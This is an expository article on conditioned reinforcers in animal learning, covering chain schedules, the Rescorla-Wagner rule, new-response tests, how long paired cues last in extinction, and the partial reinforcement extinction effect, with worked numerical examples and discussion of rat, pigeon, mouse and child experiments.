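# Strength and decay of conditioned reinforcers in chain schedules and extinction

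## Primary rewards, conditioned reinforcers and schedules of reinforcement

A conditioned reinforcer is a cue that strengthens behavior because of its past relation to a reward such as food. A colored light that regularly comes on before grain can become one, as can the click of a feeder. Psychologists have studied such cues since at least the 1930s, mostly in rats and pigeons. Much of the interest comes from trying to explain how animals learn long sequences of actions when only the last action produces food.

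A hungry pigeon is in a small box with a translucent key on one wall, lit red. After the bird has pecked at the key for a while, it turns green. More pecking turns it blue, and pecking at blue brings up a tray of grain for a few seconds. Then the key turns red again. A trained pigeon will work through this sequence over and over. Its pecks at blue are easy to explain because grain follows them. The pecks at red are harder to explain because they have never produced grain directly. They produce a green light, which a pigeon cannot eat and had no reason to work for before training.

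The three-color example is hypothetical, but it uses real equipment. *Schedules of Reinforcement* (Ferster and Skinner, 1957) describes several years of such experiments at Harvard. Ferster and Skinner lit the key from behind with colored Christmas tree lamps, kept the birds below normal body weight so that they would work for grain, and recorded the rate of pecking as a curve of total pecks against time. Most of the terms below come from that work.

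### Reinforcers, extinction and signals

Grain is a primary reinforcer because it strengthens the behavior that produces it even if it has never been paired with another reward. "Strengthens" here means only that the behavior becomes more frequent, whether or not the animal feels pleasure.

A conditioned reinforcer, by contrast, depends on the animal's history. Experimenters usually create one by pairing, which means repeatedly presenting a cue slightly before a reward. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2025) describes the standard demonstration. Rats first see a light that comes on before food. Later the experimenter gives them a lever that turns on the light but delivers no food, and they press it repeatedly.

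Conditioned reinforcers are present even in experiments that seem to use only food as a reinforcer. When a pigeon's peck operates the feeder, the bird sees the feeder's light and hears its noise before it eats. Ferster and Skinner treated all the immediate consequences of pecking in their experiments as conditioned reinforcers, which food almost always followed closely. They also wanted such cues for a practical reason, because an experimenter can time a light or a buzzer to one particular form of peck.

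Extinction is the procedure of withholding the reward that used to follow a cue or response. Oxford University Press' *Glossary* for a textbook on learning explicitly uses the word for the resulting decline as well. With the three-color pigeon, the experimenter can either disconnect the feeder and let the colors go on changing, so that pecks at red still produce green, or keep the key red, so that pecks produce nothing. Only in the first procedure could the color changes maintain the pecking by themselves, and failing to distinguish the two procedures causes a good deal of confusion.

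A discriminative stimulus is a cue that signals when, or how soon, responding will bring reward. An experimenter can make one by rewarding pecks at a green key and never rewarding pecks at a red one. Pecking then becomes frequent on green and may fall to zero on red. In the three-color sequence, green signals that pecking now will bring blue, and its arrival is also the consequence of pecking at red. It is very hard to establish whether green's arrival strengthens pecking at red or whether green acts only as a signal.

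### Schedules, simple and compound

A schedule of reinforcement is a rule that fixes which responses earn the reward. Three simple ones are enough for most of what follows:

- On a fixed-interval schedule (FI), the first response after a set time earns the reward. On FI 5 minutes, a pigeon can peck as much as it likes for five minutes to no effect, and the next peck brings grain.
- On a variable-interval schedule (VI), the time changes from one reward to the next around some average, so the bird cannot tell when the next paying peck will come.
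- On a fixed-ratio schedule (FR), a set number of responses earns the reward. On FR 100, the hundredth peck since the last grain pays.

Pecking faster completes a ratio schedule sooner, but it cannot shorten a fixed interval. Experimenters who want to control the time between a cue and food therefore usually build a chain schedule from interval schedules.

The schedules also produce different patterns of pecking. On a variable interval, a pigeon can peck at a constant rate for many hours. On a fixed interval, it typically pauses after eating and then pecks faster and faster as the next grain comes due, a pattern called a scallop. Ferster and Skinner added a visual "clock" to a fixed interval, a stimulus that changed as time passed. Once the pecking followed the clock, they ran it backward, and the scallop reversed too. The clock strongly controlled the pecking, and explaining this doesn't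 require assuming that the bird found any part of the clock rewarding.

One can build three longer arrangements from these parts. Suppose each consists of three 30-second fixed intervals, with grain only at the end of the third.

| Arrangement | What the pigeon sees | What the peck that completes an interval does |
|---|---|---|
| Chain schedule | Red, then green, then blue | Changes the color; after blue, brings grain |
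| Tandem schedule | Red throughout | Nothing visible; after the last interval, brings grain |
| Second-order schedule | Red throughout, with brief white flashes | Produces a flash; after the last interval, a flash and grain |

In the chain schedule, the key stays red for at least 30 seconds, and the first peck after that turns it green and starts the next interval. Each signaled stage is called a link. Red marks the initial link, which is farthest from grain, and blue marks the terminal link. The tandem schedule has the same response requirements and timing, but the key color does not change between intervals. In the second-order schedule, each completed interval counts as a single response toward a ratio requirement, and the bird receives grain after completing three intervals.

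All three arrangements require at least 90 seconds and three well-timed pecks for each delivery of grain, so any difference in behavior must come from the lights. This makes the tandem schedule an important control. If a pigeon pecks faster in the first 30 seconds of the chain than in the first 30 seconds of the tandem, the coming change to green is probably raising the rate. If it pecks more slowly, red is probably signaling that grain is a long way off. Both effects can operate at once, and a response rate shows only the net result. Ferster and Skinner included both in their definition of a chain, in which the second stimulus comes to control the pecking suited to its own link and its arrival reinforces pecking in the link before.

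A second-order schedule avoids part of this problem because its flash is the same every time and does not by itself indicate how many intervals remain. In the mouse experiments in *Nicotine enhances the ability of cues to control behavior*, a one-second light and sound cue followed each completed unit, and every fourth unit also produced sucrose. Each unit required 1, 3, 10 or 30 responses in random order, an average of 11, so a mouse made about 44 responses for each sucrose reward. The mice had already learned that this cue accompanied sucrose.

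In *Effects of locus of a brief stimulus in a second-order schedule*, Richards and Blackman had pigeons complete four equal fixed intervals on one key, after which a light on a second key signaled that a single peck there would bring food. In one condition, a brief color appeared at the end of each of the first three intervals but never at the end of the fourth, so it never came just before food. In another, no brief color appeared, which made the sequence a tandem schedule. Comparisons of this kind can show whether a brief stimulus must be paired with food to affect behavior, or whether regularly marking the ends of intervals is enough.

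### A rule for gaining and losing value

It helps to have a definite, if oversimplified, account of what pairing and extinction do to a cue. The psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published the standard one in 1972. For a single cue, it is

V(t+1) = V(t) + α(R − V(t)).

V(t) is the cue's value before presentation t, and V(t+1) is its value afterward. R is the reward received, here 1 for grain and 0 for no grain. The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1 and sets how strongly each presentation affects the value. The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward the cue predicted, and the value doesn't change when this error is zero.

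In this example, a new light starts at zero, α is 0.5 to keep the arithmetic easy, and the bird sees the light three times with grain and then three times without.

| Presentation | Grain? | Calculation | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0) | 0.5 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) | 0.75 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.75 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.75) | 0.875 |
| 4 | No | 0.875 + 0.5 × (0 − 0.875) | 0.438 |
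| 5 | No | 0.438 + 0.5 × (0 − 0.438) | 0.219 |
| 6 | No | 0.219 + 0.5 × (0 − 0.219) | 0.109 |

Under this rule, a cue's value rises quickly and then levels off, and it falls the same way. During extinction, the cue keeps a fraction 1 − α of its value at each presentation. With α at 0.5, one unrewarded presentation halves the value; with α at 0.1, halving it takes about seven. The rule therefore predicts that strong and weak cues lose value in the same proportion, so the strong cue keeps the higher value throughout, though animals may not follow this pattern.

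When several cues appear together, the full rule subtracts their combined value from R. Suppose our light has reached 0.875 and the experimenter now sounds a new tone along with it before grain. The prediction error is only 0.125, so the tone gains about 0.06, instead of the 0.5 it would have gained by itself. Psychologists find this effect in animals and call it blocking. It shows that a cue paired with a reward becomes a good conditioned reinforcer only if the reward is partly unexpected.

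The rule predicts behavior after extinction less well. An extinguished response often reappears simply because time has passed, which Oxford University Press lists as spontaneous recovery. It can also return when the animal moves to a different setting. The equation accounts for neither effect, so under it a light that ended the day at 0.109 should still be at 0.109 a week later. At least some of the original learning evidently survives extinction, so a cue that has stopped working may not have become neutral again.

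### Strength, duration and reach

The question of whether a conditioned reinforcer is "powerful" combines three separate questions, and answering one does not answer the others.

- Strength: how much behavior will the cue support now, while its relation to reward is intact?
- Duration: once the reward stops, how many presentations, or how much time, does it take for the cue to lose its power?
- Reach: how many steps back from the reward can a cue stand and still strengthen the behavior that produces it?

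One light could support rapid pecking today but have no effect after twenty presentations without grain, while another could support only modest pecking but continue to do so for weeks. In the equation, V is strength, and duration depends on α. The equation has no term for reach because it describes a cue that comes directly before the reward, which the red light never does.

Red can gain value only if we also assume that situations can become conditioned reinforcers. *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour* shows why, using a model animal that must perform several correct actions in a row to reach a reward. If only the reward can reinforce actions, the animal learns only the last one. Earlier correct actions take effort and bring no reward, so they end up with the same negative value as mistakes. If situations can become conditioned reinforcers, the situation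 just before the reward acquires value, and reaching it then reinforces the action that led there. This process repeats step by step back to the start of the sequence.

The same idea works in the three-color case if we replace R with the current value of the next light. With α again at 0.5, the values after each complete run through the chain are as follows.

| Run | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
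| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.313 | 0.688 | 0.938 |

Red gains no value until the third run. With enough runs, though, the values of all three lights approach 1, so this version predicts slow learning in the early links but no lasting weakness there. For value to fall with distance from food, it has to be discounted at each step. If each light takes on only 90 percent of the next light's value, blue settles at 1, green at 0.9 and red at 0.81. Experiments are needed to show how steeply value falls in real animals, and whether it depends on the number of links or the time to food. One influential proposal, delay reduction, is that a cue's strength depends on how much its onset shortens the expected wait.

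The same questions arise for artificial neural networks trained by reward, because the reward often comes only after many steps, and training may strengthen useful intermediate steps. The questions are how strong these learned tendencies are, how long they last after the reward stops, and how many steps before the reward they form.

### Acquired value or guidance

We have so far described cues as "having" value, which assumes one side of the main dispute about them. On the value reading, green has become valuable to the pigeon, so its arrival strengthens pecking at red much as grain strengthens pecking at blue. On the guidance reading, only grain strengthens pecking, and the colors only show the pigeon where it is in the sequence. The pigeon pecks at red because doing so at that point leads eventually to grain.

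Rigoli explains the distinction in terms of ends and means. Suppose every outcome has a score for how desirable it is in itself. Chocolate might score 10 and the fridge that holds it 0, even though a person who wants chocolate will walk to the fridge. On the value reading, pairing can give a cue a positive score of its own. If the cue only guides the animal, its score stays at zero, and the animal seeks it for the sake of what comes next.

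Rats may press a lever for a food-paired light because they expect food to follow it, as it always has, so their pressing does not show that the light is itself reinforcing. A better test is to make the food unattractive, for instance by pairing it with illness, and then check whether the animal still works for the cue. However, a pigeon that no longer wanted grain might keep pecking at red out of habit, even if green did not reinforce the pecking. The test is cleaner when the response is new, because the animal has never performed it for food and only the cue could have reinforced it.

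## Whether a paired cue can teach a new response, and for how long

In the new-response test, a cue has to establish an action that the animal has never performed for food. The test has four steps:

1. The experimenter presents a cue, such as a tone, together with food many times. There is no lever in the box, and the food comes whatever the rat does.
2. The food stops.
3. The experimenter puts two levers in the box. Pressing one sounds the tone for a few seconds, and pressing the other does nothing.
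4. The experimenter counts the presses on both levers, over one session or many.

Fernando, Murray and Milton (2013), in *The amygdala*, describe essentially this procedure as the way to study conditioned reinforcement with rewards. If the rat comes to prefer the tone lever, the tone is the obvious explanation. In *Cues Paired with either Rapid or Slower Self-Administered Cocaine Injections* (2011), seven rats that had received water together with a light and tone were then given two new levers. They pressed more on the lever that produced the light and tone, even though it delivered no water.

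### What the controls exclude

The second lever is there because hungry rats in a small box are restless and explore, so they press levers even when pressing does nothing. If the tone only made the rat more active, presses on both levers should rise. Rats can also prefer one side of the box from the start. To deal with this, *Activation of Exchange Protein Activated by cAMP in the Rat Basolateral Amygdala* (2014), which used nose-poke holes instead of levers, counted pokes at the inactive hole only after the first poke at the active one, because until then the rat could not have known that either hole did anything.

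An inactive lever doesn't rule out the possibility that rats simply like lights and noises, since the box is dull and a rat may work for any change in it. Ruling this out requires a cue that the animal knows equally well but that has no relation to reward. *Preconditioned cues have no value* (2017) describes a test in which one lever produced two seconds of a reward-paired cue and the other produced two seconds of an unrewarded cue. The rats pressed the first lever at a higher rate and the second only a little. Alternatively, a separate group of animals can receive the same number of cues and rewards at unrelated times, and then take the same lever test.

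A subtler problem is that a cue can excite the rat while it is at the active lever, so the extra activity produces more presses there than on the lever across the box. Experimenters can check this with a yoked rat, which receives the cue whenever its partner earns one, regardless of what the yoked rat is doing. If excitement alone explains the pressing, the yoked rat should press about as much as its partner.

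The response also has to differ meaningfully from what the animal has already learned. *Function matters*, a 2018 review of clicker training, found only one experiment that had tested whether a clicker could train a new behavior. The animals had already learned to press a lever, and the new behavior was pressing a flap, which took the same movement. They may just have transferred the old response to a new object.

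### Skinner's empty feeder

Skinner published an early version of the test in 1938. Four hungry rats first learned to come to a food tray at the sound of the feeder, which accompanied each of 60 pellet deliveries. Skinner then connected the empty feeder to a lever, so that pressing the lever produced the sound for the first time but never produced food.

All four rats pressed a considerable number of times. Skinner compared their records with those of rats that had earned a similar amount of food by pressing and then stopped receiving it. Total presses were of the same order, but the rats working for the sound never reached the high initial rate of the others. He called their records flattened extinction curves. On his account, the sound was reinforcing the lever press while losing its power to do so.

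Skinner's empty-feeder experiment used four rats and a single lever, with no unpaired group, and would not satisfy a modern reviewer. His untrained rats pressed the lever between one and ten or more times an hour without any reward. In a related experiment, he also recorded pressing after the rats had learned about the feeder's sound but before the feeder was connected to the lever, and the rate had gone up in perhaps a majority of cases. Skinner thought the rats had learned to approach the tray at the sound and would now approach it after almost any added stimulation, including the noise and feel of the lever. If he was right, this is still conditioned reinforcement, by a cue that resembles the trained one. However, some of the pressing in the empty-feeder experiment might then have occurred without the feeder's sound, and the design gives no way to tell how much.

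### Bugelski's click and the changed-conditions explanation

In the same year, Bugelski published a comparison that used an already learned response instead of a new one. Rats first learned to press a lever that delivered a pellet and a click. Bugelski then stopped the pellets for all the rats but kept the click for some. The rats that still heard the click went on pressing longer than the others.

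This result would be expected if the click was a reinforcer, but generalization decrement, the weakening of learned behavior when the situation changes, could also explain it. The more the situation changes, the weaker the behavior becomes. When extinction began, the rats with the click lost only the pellets, while the other rats lost both the pellets and the click. The rats without the click should therefore stop sooner even if it had never reinforced anything and was only part of the setting in which they had learned to press. The same explanation could account for a similar, later finding with drugs, that rats that have been taking cocaine keep responding longer after the supply stops if the cocaine cue still appears.

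A different training procedure would distinguish the two explanations. Suppose that during training only half of the presses produce a click and a pellet together, and the other half produce neither. The rats would then be used to silence after a press, but a click without a pellet would be new to them. If rats keep pressing because extinction resembles training, those that get no click in extinction should now press longer. If the click reinforces pressing, those that hear it should still press longer. Bugelski's design cannot separate these explanations because his rats always heard the click in training.

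The new-response test mostly avoids the problem because the rat has no trained lever press to preserve, and both levers are equally unlike anything in its training. This is the main reason to trust it more than an extinction comparison, even though its effects tend to be smaller.

### A measurement that uses up what it measures

Every time the rat earns the tone in a new-response test, it hears the tone without food. This is also the procedure for extinguishing the tone, so the test weakens the tone's ability to reinforce while measuring it.

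Under the previous section's rule for gaining and losing value, a rat that earns an unrewarded cue more often weakens it faster. Suppose two rats start with a cue at full value, 1, and each unrewarded presentation removes a tenth of the remaining value. If the first rat earns the cue 20 times in the first session and the second earns it 5 times, the cue's value falls to about 0.12 for the first rat and 0.59 for the second. On the second day, the first rat may well press less because its cue is weaker. An experimenter who measured only how many days the pressing lasted could conclude that the cue had been less effective for the first rat, when it had been more effective. The number of unpaired presentations is a fairer measure than the number of days, though few comparisons use it.

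Continuing to give food after the cue would avoid the decay, but it would also make it unclear whether the cue itself was reinforcing the response. Skinner trained twelve rats to press when a buzzer was on, and seven completed the series. Over four days their pressing in silence fell from 202 presses an hour to 89. Skinner then arranged that every five minutes a press in silence turned on the buzzer, and the next press brought food. Pressing in silence rose to 121 an hour on the first day, then 163, then 143. It did not steadily decline, because food still followed the buzzer. But a press in silence now put the rats one press away from food, so they could have been working for the pellet, with the buzzer only guiding them. Removing the food from the new-response test rules out this explanation but makes the effect temporary. Experimenters can slow the loss by occasionally pairing the cue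 with food again, away from the lever.

### Twenty-eight days without the drug

Most new-response tests last one or a few sessions. In *Effects of dose on acquisition and persistence of a new response*, Robertson and Jutkiewicz (2020) aimed to follow the effect until it disappeared. Their reward was remifentanil, an opioid that a pump delivered into a vein. They chose it because it clears quickly, so each infusion would wear off before the next cue.

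The experiment used 48 male rats and three doses of the drug: 1, 3.2 and 10 micrograms per kilogram. At each dose, eight rats received the drug together with a two-second cue of white noise and light, 20 times a day for five days. Another eight received the same number of infusions and cues, but timed independently of each other. Then the drug stopped, and all the rats had an hour a day with two nose-poke holes. The first poke at the active hole produced the noise and light, and each later poke had a 50% chance of producing them. The inactive hole did nothing. Testing lasted 28 sessions, by which time the groups no longer differed.

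Averaged over the three doses, each rat made these numbers of pokes over the whole 28 sessions:

| Training | Active hole | Inactive hole | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue together with drug | 320.6 | 110.0 | 210.6 |
| Cue and drug at unrelated times | 222.2 | 98.6 | 123.6 |

Pairing evidently mattered, since the paired rats preferred the active hole more strongly than the unpaired rats did, and the difference was statistically significant. But the unpaired rats also preferred the active hole, and their preference was more than half as large. Pairing added 87 pokes per rat, or about three per one-hour session. An experiment with only an inactive hole as its control would have attributed the paired rats' entire preference, 211 pokes, to the drug pairing.

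The preference in the unpaired rats has two plausible explanations. Noise and light may be mildly reinforcing to rats by themselves, or the independent clocks may have produced some accidental pairings, which Robertson and Jutkiewicz estimate at 10 to 20 of the 100 cues. They think these pairings could have had at most a weak effect, because in earlier work a single session of 20 true pairings was too few to make the cue a reinforcer. In another earlier experiment, rats did not come to work for a cue that had been paired with saline infusions, which counts against the idea that noise and light are reinforcing by themselves. The 2020 experiment had no saline group, so it cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

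It is hard to say how long the effect lasted, because none of the single-day comparisons between paired and unpaired rats reached significance. Robertson and Jutkiewicz therefore used an effect size, Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the spread among individuals. By convention, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. They found medium or large effects up to day 20 at the middle dose and up to day 28 at the highest dose, but on no day at the lowest dose.

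With eight rats in each group, though, the standard error of d is about 0.5, so a medium effect on any one day could easily be chance. A run of such days is better evidence, but the days are not independent, because the same rats are tested each day and one very active rat can raise its group's average for weeks. The rats did vary widely. The standard deviation of active pokes in the paired groups was 204, nearly two-thirds of the average. Dose had no significant effect either, so the experiment does not establish that a bigger reward makes a cue last longer. "Around three weeks" is a fair description of the result, but the true duration could be much shorter or longer.

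Even so, the cue kept its effect for a long time without the reward. At roughly 11 active pokes a session, half of them producing the cue, the average paired rat had seen the cue without the reward well over 100 times by day 20, more than the number of pairings it had received. If each of these presentations had removed a tenth of the remaining value, as in the example of the two rats, almost none would have been left after the first couple of weeks. So either these cues extinguish much more slowly than that, or some of the lost value comes back between sessions.

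A cue probably regains some of its strength between sessions through spontaneous recovery. Skinner extinguished a rat's lever press in one session and returned the rat to the lever 47 hours later, without having fed it for pressing in between. The rat began pressing at many times the rate at which it had ended the first session. Fernando and colleagues define extinction as the formation of a second memory, that the cue now comes without reward, which inhibits the first memory in a particular setting without erasing it. If a cue recovers overnight in the same way as the lever press, each session of a daily test starts with the cue partly restored.

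### Food cues and drug cues

Cues for drugs seem to outlast cues for food, although the experiments differ in length. Skinner's four rats produced their flattened curves in one session, whereas the drug experiments run for weeks. According to Robertson and Jutkiewicz, earlier studies found rats still working for drug-paired cues after 14 and 16 days of daily testing. In another study, by Di Ciano and Everitt in 2004, cues for cocaine or heroin were still effective after as long as 59 days.

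These figures do not show that the drug is responsible. The 14- and 16-day studies stopped before pressing had fallen to control levels, so they give only a minimum duration. The 59-day result came from tests with gaps between them, which meant fewer unpaired presentations per week and more time for recovery. Skinner's rats had 60 pairings and heard the feeder at every press, while the remifentanil rats had 100 pairings and saw the cue at about half of their pokes. The drug experiments also differ from one another in ways that could matter. Di Ciano and Everitt's rats had given themselves the drug, while the remifentanil rats received it regardless of what they did.

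A fair comparison would pair a cue with food for one group and with a drug for another, the same number of times, and then count how many times each cue can be presented alone before it stops reinforcing responses. Experimenters would also need to decide how hungry the food group should be during the test. Skinner's rats were hungry, while the remifentanil rats had food and water freely available in their home cages. Without such a comparison, the lasting effect of drug cues could be due as much to the testing schedule as to the drug.

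### Does fading count against acquired value?

Both the guidance reading and the value reading predict that pressing will fade in these tests, so the fading does not favor either one. On the guidance reading, the rat presses because the tone has always meant food, and quits once it learns otherwise. On the value reading, the tone has gained value of its own from being paired with food, but it can lose that value when the pairing stops. In the rule from the previous section, value is lost in the same way as it was gained. The speed of the decline does not help much either, because neither reading predicts how many times the tone must sound without food before the rat stops pressing.

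A decline in pressing does not show that the cue has permanently weakened, because the animal may have learned that this lever, in this box, is no longer worth pressing. Testing whether the same cue can teach another new response would help to tell whether the cue has weakened or the animal has just stopped pressing this lever. Testing in a different box would show whether the cue's power had been lost or only suppressed.

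The early sessions are more informative than the late ones because they show that a cue can establish an action that food never followed. Habit cannot explain this, and with good controls, neither can curiosity or restlessness. A cue that only signaled an already learned response would not need to establish a new one. Differences between individuals also hint that knowing what a cue predicts may not be enough to make an animal work for it. When a cue for reward comes on, some rats, called sign-trackers, approach the cue, and others, called goal-trackers, go to the place where the reward arrives. Robertson and Jutkiewicz cite a finding that sign-trackers made significantly more nose pokes for a remifentanil cue than goal-trackers did, even though goal-trackers also respond to such cues.

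A defender of guidance can still reply that the rat presses the new lever because it mistakenly expects food. Answering this objection requires the test described earlier, with the food made unattractive before the levers appear.

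## How occasional pairing affects durability

Skinner's rats heard the feeder with every one of their 60 pellets, and they produced their whole curve of pressing for the sound alone in one session. In the 1950s, several psychologists tried to build a more durable conditioned reinforcer by making reward less regular. An experimenter can do this in two places:

- Between the cue and the food. During training, a buzzer might sound 100 times, with food after only 10 of them.
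- Between the response and the cue. During the test, a press might sound the buzzer only occasionally, say every tenth time.

If the buzzer sounds after only some presses during the test, pressing should last longer even if the buzzer is no more durable. Suppose the buzzer stops reinforcing presses after 11 presentations without food. A rat that hears it at every press will reach that point in 11 presses, while a rat that hears it at every tenth press will take 110. The buzzer loses the same amount of strength each time it sounds, but a count of presses would make it look ten times as durable. In contrast, giving food after only some of the buzzer's presentations during training might change how much strength it later loses each time it sounds without food.

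### Zimmerman's buzzer

*Discrimination learning by preschool-aged children based on secondary reinforcement* (Fort, 1962) describes an experiment that Donald Zimmerman published in 1957. Thirsty rats first learned to respond to a buzzer to get water. Zimmerman gradually made the water rarer, until it followed only 10% of the buzzes. He then stopped the water and put a bar in the box. Pressing the bar sounded the buzzer on a fixed-interval schedule, and the rats pressed often and persistently.

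This experiment can't show which of the two changes mattered. Fox and King tested them separately in a 1961 experiment that Fort also describes. They trained hungry rats with food after either 10% or 100% of buzzes. They then split each group into three for testing, with the buzzer following none, 10% or 100% of bar presses. The effect was strongest when both the food in training and the buzzer in testing were occasional. The arithmetic above could explain why an occasional buzzer helped, but not why occasional food did.

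In 1959 Zimmerman published a second experiment, in which the starting box opened onto a runway. When the buzzer sounded, the rats learned to run to a goal box that held food only some of the time. Later, pressing a bar in the starting box sounded the buzzer and let them into the runway, and the rats kept pressing it even though the goal box no longer held any food.

A rat in a small box may press a bar simply to get out. *The reward value of getting out of a starting box* (Wike, Platt and Knowles, 1962) tested this with four groups of rats that had never learned anything about the buzzer. Two groups could leave the box after pressing, and they pressed as often as rats with the full training. The other two stayed confined and pressed significantly less.

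Wike and Platt (1962), in *Reinforcement schedules and bar pressing*, also varied the parts of Zimmerman's procedure separately. They gave food on every training trial or only some, sounded the buzzer for every press or only some, and in one condition gave access to the runway with no buzzer. None of these changes made a significant difference. The experiment may have been too insensitive to detect one, but the untrained rats pressed just as often, so there is little reason to credit the buzzer for the runway result. This objection does not apply to the 1957 experiment because it had no runway.

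### When the pairing never stops

Another way to keep a cue reinforcing is to continue pairing it with food, as long as the food doesn't also reward the response. Zimmerman, Hanford and Brown (1967) used this method with key pecking in *Effects of conditioned reinforcement frequency in an intermittent free-feeding situation*. (This is Joseph Zimmerman, not Donald.) Free grain arrived at irregular times, but only if the bird had not pecked for six seconds, so pecking could delay grain but never produce it. Pecks produced only the brief stimulus changes that normally accompanied grain.

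The experiment alternated between two conditions. In one, pecks produced these stimuli on a variable-interval schedule that always averaged one minute. In the other, the average was 1, 3, 6 or 12 minutes, or pecks produced nothing. The birds pecked more slowly in the second condition as the stimuli became rarer. This change often affected pecking in the first condition too, as also happens with food.

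The stimuli probably kept their power to reinforce pecking because every free delivery of grain paired them with food again. They seem unlikely to have guided the bird toward grain, since pecking only delayed it, although a bird might not have learned this. The result also implies that while a cue keeps its power, presenting it less often supports less pecking, so any advantage of occasional cues has to come from how long pecking lasts after the food stops.

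### Fewer pairings, stronger preferences

In 1959, Klein varied how often the cue came with food. Six groups of rats ran to a distinctive goal box that held food on 100%, 90%, 80%, 60%, 40% or 20% of trials. Klein then gave them 20 trials in a T-shaped maze with the old goal box at the end of one arm and a new box at the end of the other. According to Fort, the groups that had found food less often preferred the old box more strongly.

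A preference of this kind could mean that the box was more attractive from the start or that it lost its attraction more slowly. D'Amato, Lachman and Kivy had used a longer test the year before, with 30 unrewarded trials. Some of their rats had found food in the goal box every time, and others half the time. The half-rewarded rats showed the stronger preference during the last 15 trials, which looks more like slower loss than greater initial attraction.

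Fort ran a similar experiment with 112 kindergarten children. Pressing a button lit a colored light and sometimes delivered a candy. In the six groups with occasional candy, each child earned 15 candies, over either 25 presses (60% rewarded) or 75 presses (20%). The light came on at every press for some groups and only with candy for others. Then the candy stopped, and the children could play for up to ten minutes with two new buttons. One turned on the light that had come with candy, and the other turned on a different light.

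Among children who had earned candy on 20% of presses, those who had seen the light on every press pressed its button about 64 more times than the other button. When the light had come on only with candy and nothing had happened on the other presses, the difference was about 13. The unreliable light therefore supported a much stronger preference than the perfectly reliable one after the same number of candies, but it had also appeared 75 times instead of 15. And among children who had earned candy on 60% of presses, the strongest preference, about 63 presses, came from those who had seen the light only with candy and a different light whenever there was none.

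The instructions make the preferences hard to interpret. Fort told the children that playing with the "right" button would win them a second charm, without saying which button was right. A child could reasonably have taken the candy light as a hint.

### What the simple rule predicts

These results are hard to explain with the learning rule from the first section. With α = 0.2, each presentation moves the cue's value a fifth of the way toward 1 if there is food and toward 0 if there isn't. A cue that always comes with food ends up at 1. If a cue comes with food half the time, the upward and downward steps balance at an average value of 0.5. If rewarded and unrewarded presentations strictly alternate, the value moves between about 0.44 and 0.56.

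Now the food stops. Each unrewarded presentation leaves 80% of the remaining value, so after n presentations the two cues are at 0.8ⁿ and 0.5 × 0.8ⁿ:

| Presentations without food | Always paired before | Paired half the time before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.410 | 0.205 |
| 7 | 0.210 | 0.105 |
| 8 | 0.168 | 0.084 |
| 10 | 0.107 | 0.054 |
| 11 | 0.086 | 0.043 |

The always-paired cue's strength falls below 0.1 after 11 presentations, while the half-paired cue starts weaker and falls below 0.1 after 8. A buzzer followed by water on 10% of presentations, like Zimmerman's, would start at only about 0.1.

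Using the same α for reward and non-reward is a simplification. Sanderson, Austen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Probability and Rate of Reinforcement in Negative Prediction Error Learning* that the original model assumes animals learn faster from reward than from its absence, so a cue's value need not match the proportion of rewarded trials. If we keep α at 0.2 for food and lower it to 0.1 for no food, the half-paired cue settles at about 0.67. The always-paired cue takes 22 presentations to fall below 0.1, and the half-paired cue takes 19. The order stays the same because the half-paired cue never starts higher, and both cues lose the same proportion of their value with each presentation.

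Behavior that was rewarded only some of the time often lasts longer in extinction than behavior that was rewarded every time. Psychologists call this the partial reinforcement extinction effect. *Avian Emotions*, a review of fear and frustration in birds, calls the effect ubiquitous. It also occurs with cues for unpleasant events. In *Partial Reinforcement of a Conditioned Emotional Response*, Hilton (1967) gave rats a warning cue that suppressed their bar pressing. The suppression lasted longer in extinction if the unpleasant event had followed the cue only some of the time.

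The effect would be harder to interpret at an earlier step in a sequence. Suppose an animal must make two different responses in order, with a signal between them, and intermittent reward at the end makes both responses last longer in extinction. The first response never produces the reward directly. It could last longer because the signal had become a more durable reinforcer, or because the animal took longer to learn that the whole sequence no longer produced the reward.

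### Difficulty of noticing that reward has stopped

If food has always followed a buzzer, a single buzz without food is already something new. If food has followed half the time, the animal has met many unrewarded buzzes, and extinction looks much like training at first. We can put rough numbers on this by asking how long a run of unrewarded presentations has to be before there was less than a 5% chance of it under the old arrangement:

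| Food followed the cue | Unrewarded run needed | Presentations until the rule's value is below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 | 11 |
| Half the time | 5 | 8 |
| One time in ten | 29 | 1 |

An animal that stopped responding only when it had good evidence of a change would show the partial reinforcement extinction effect, even if it learned nothing unusual about the cue's value. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* describes a similar process in a simulation by Redish and colleagues, where an artificial agent used the time since its last reward to infer whether it was still in the training situation. The agent also persisted longer after occasional reward. The simulation shows that this mechanism can produce the effect, though animals may not use it.

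In a related account, an animal gives up after missing a certain number of expected rewards. If that number is five, the animal gives up after five unrewarded trials when every training trial was rewarded, and after ten when half were. Lowe, Almér and colleagues (2017), in *Affective–associative two-process theory*, list this among the main explanations of the effect.

It is unclear whether animals count trials or measure time. When cues are equally long, a half-paired cue brings fewer rewards both per trial and per second. Sanderson and colleagues separated the two in mice by comparing a cue that averaged 10 seconds and brought sucrose on half of its trials with one that averaged 20 seconds and always brought it. The total time with each cue and the number of rewards were the same. In two experiments, with 31 and 16 mice, visits to the food tray during the cue declined at about the same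 rate for both cues.

The mice had still learned the difference between the cues, since they searched the tray more just after the reliable cue ended without sucrose. The evidence that extinction did not differ was only modest, favoring no difference by factors of about two to three. In 2019, Chan and Harris found an effect in rats when they matched reward rate in this way. The number of trials therefore seems to matter for rats, while the results from mice fit a time-based account better.

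### Learning to persist

A different explanation is that occasional reward teaches an animal to keep responding when reward doesn't come. In Abram Amsel's frustration theory, a missing reward frustrates an animal that expected one. If the animal responds again while frustrated and then gets food, frustration becomes a signal for responding. Extinction is very frustrating, so an animal trained this way keeps responding. An animal that has always received food has had no chance to learn this.

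Memory could produce the same durability without any emotion. When trials come close together, an animal may still remember the last one. *Avian Emotions* explains that a partially rewarded animal learns to respond after remembering unrewarded trials as well as rewarded ones, so extinction is less of a change from what it is used to.

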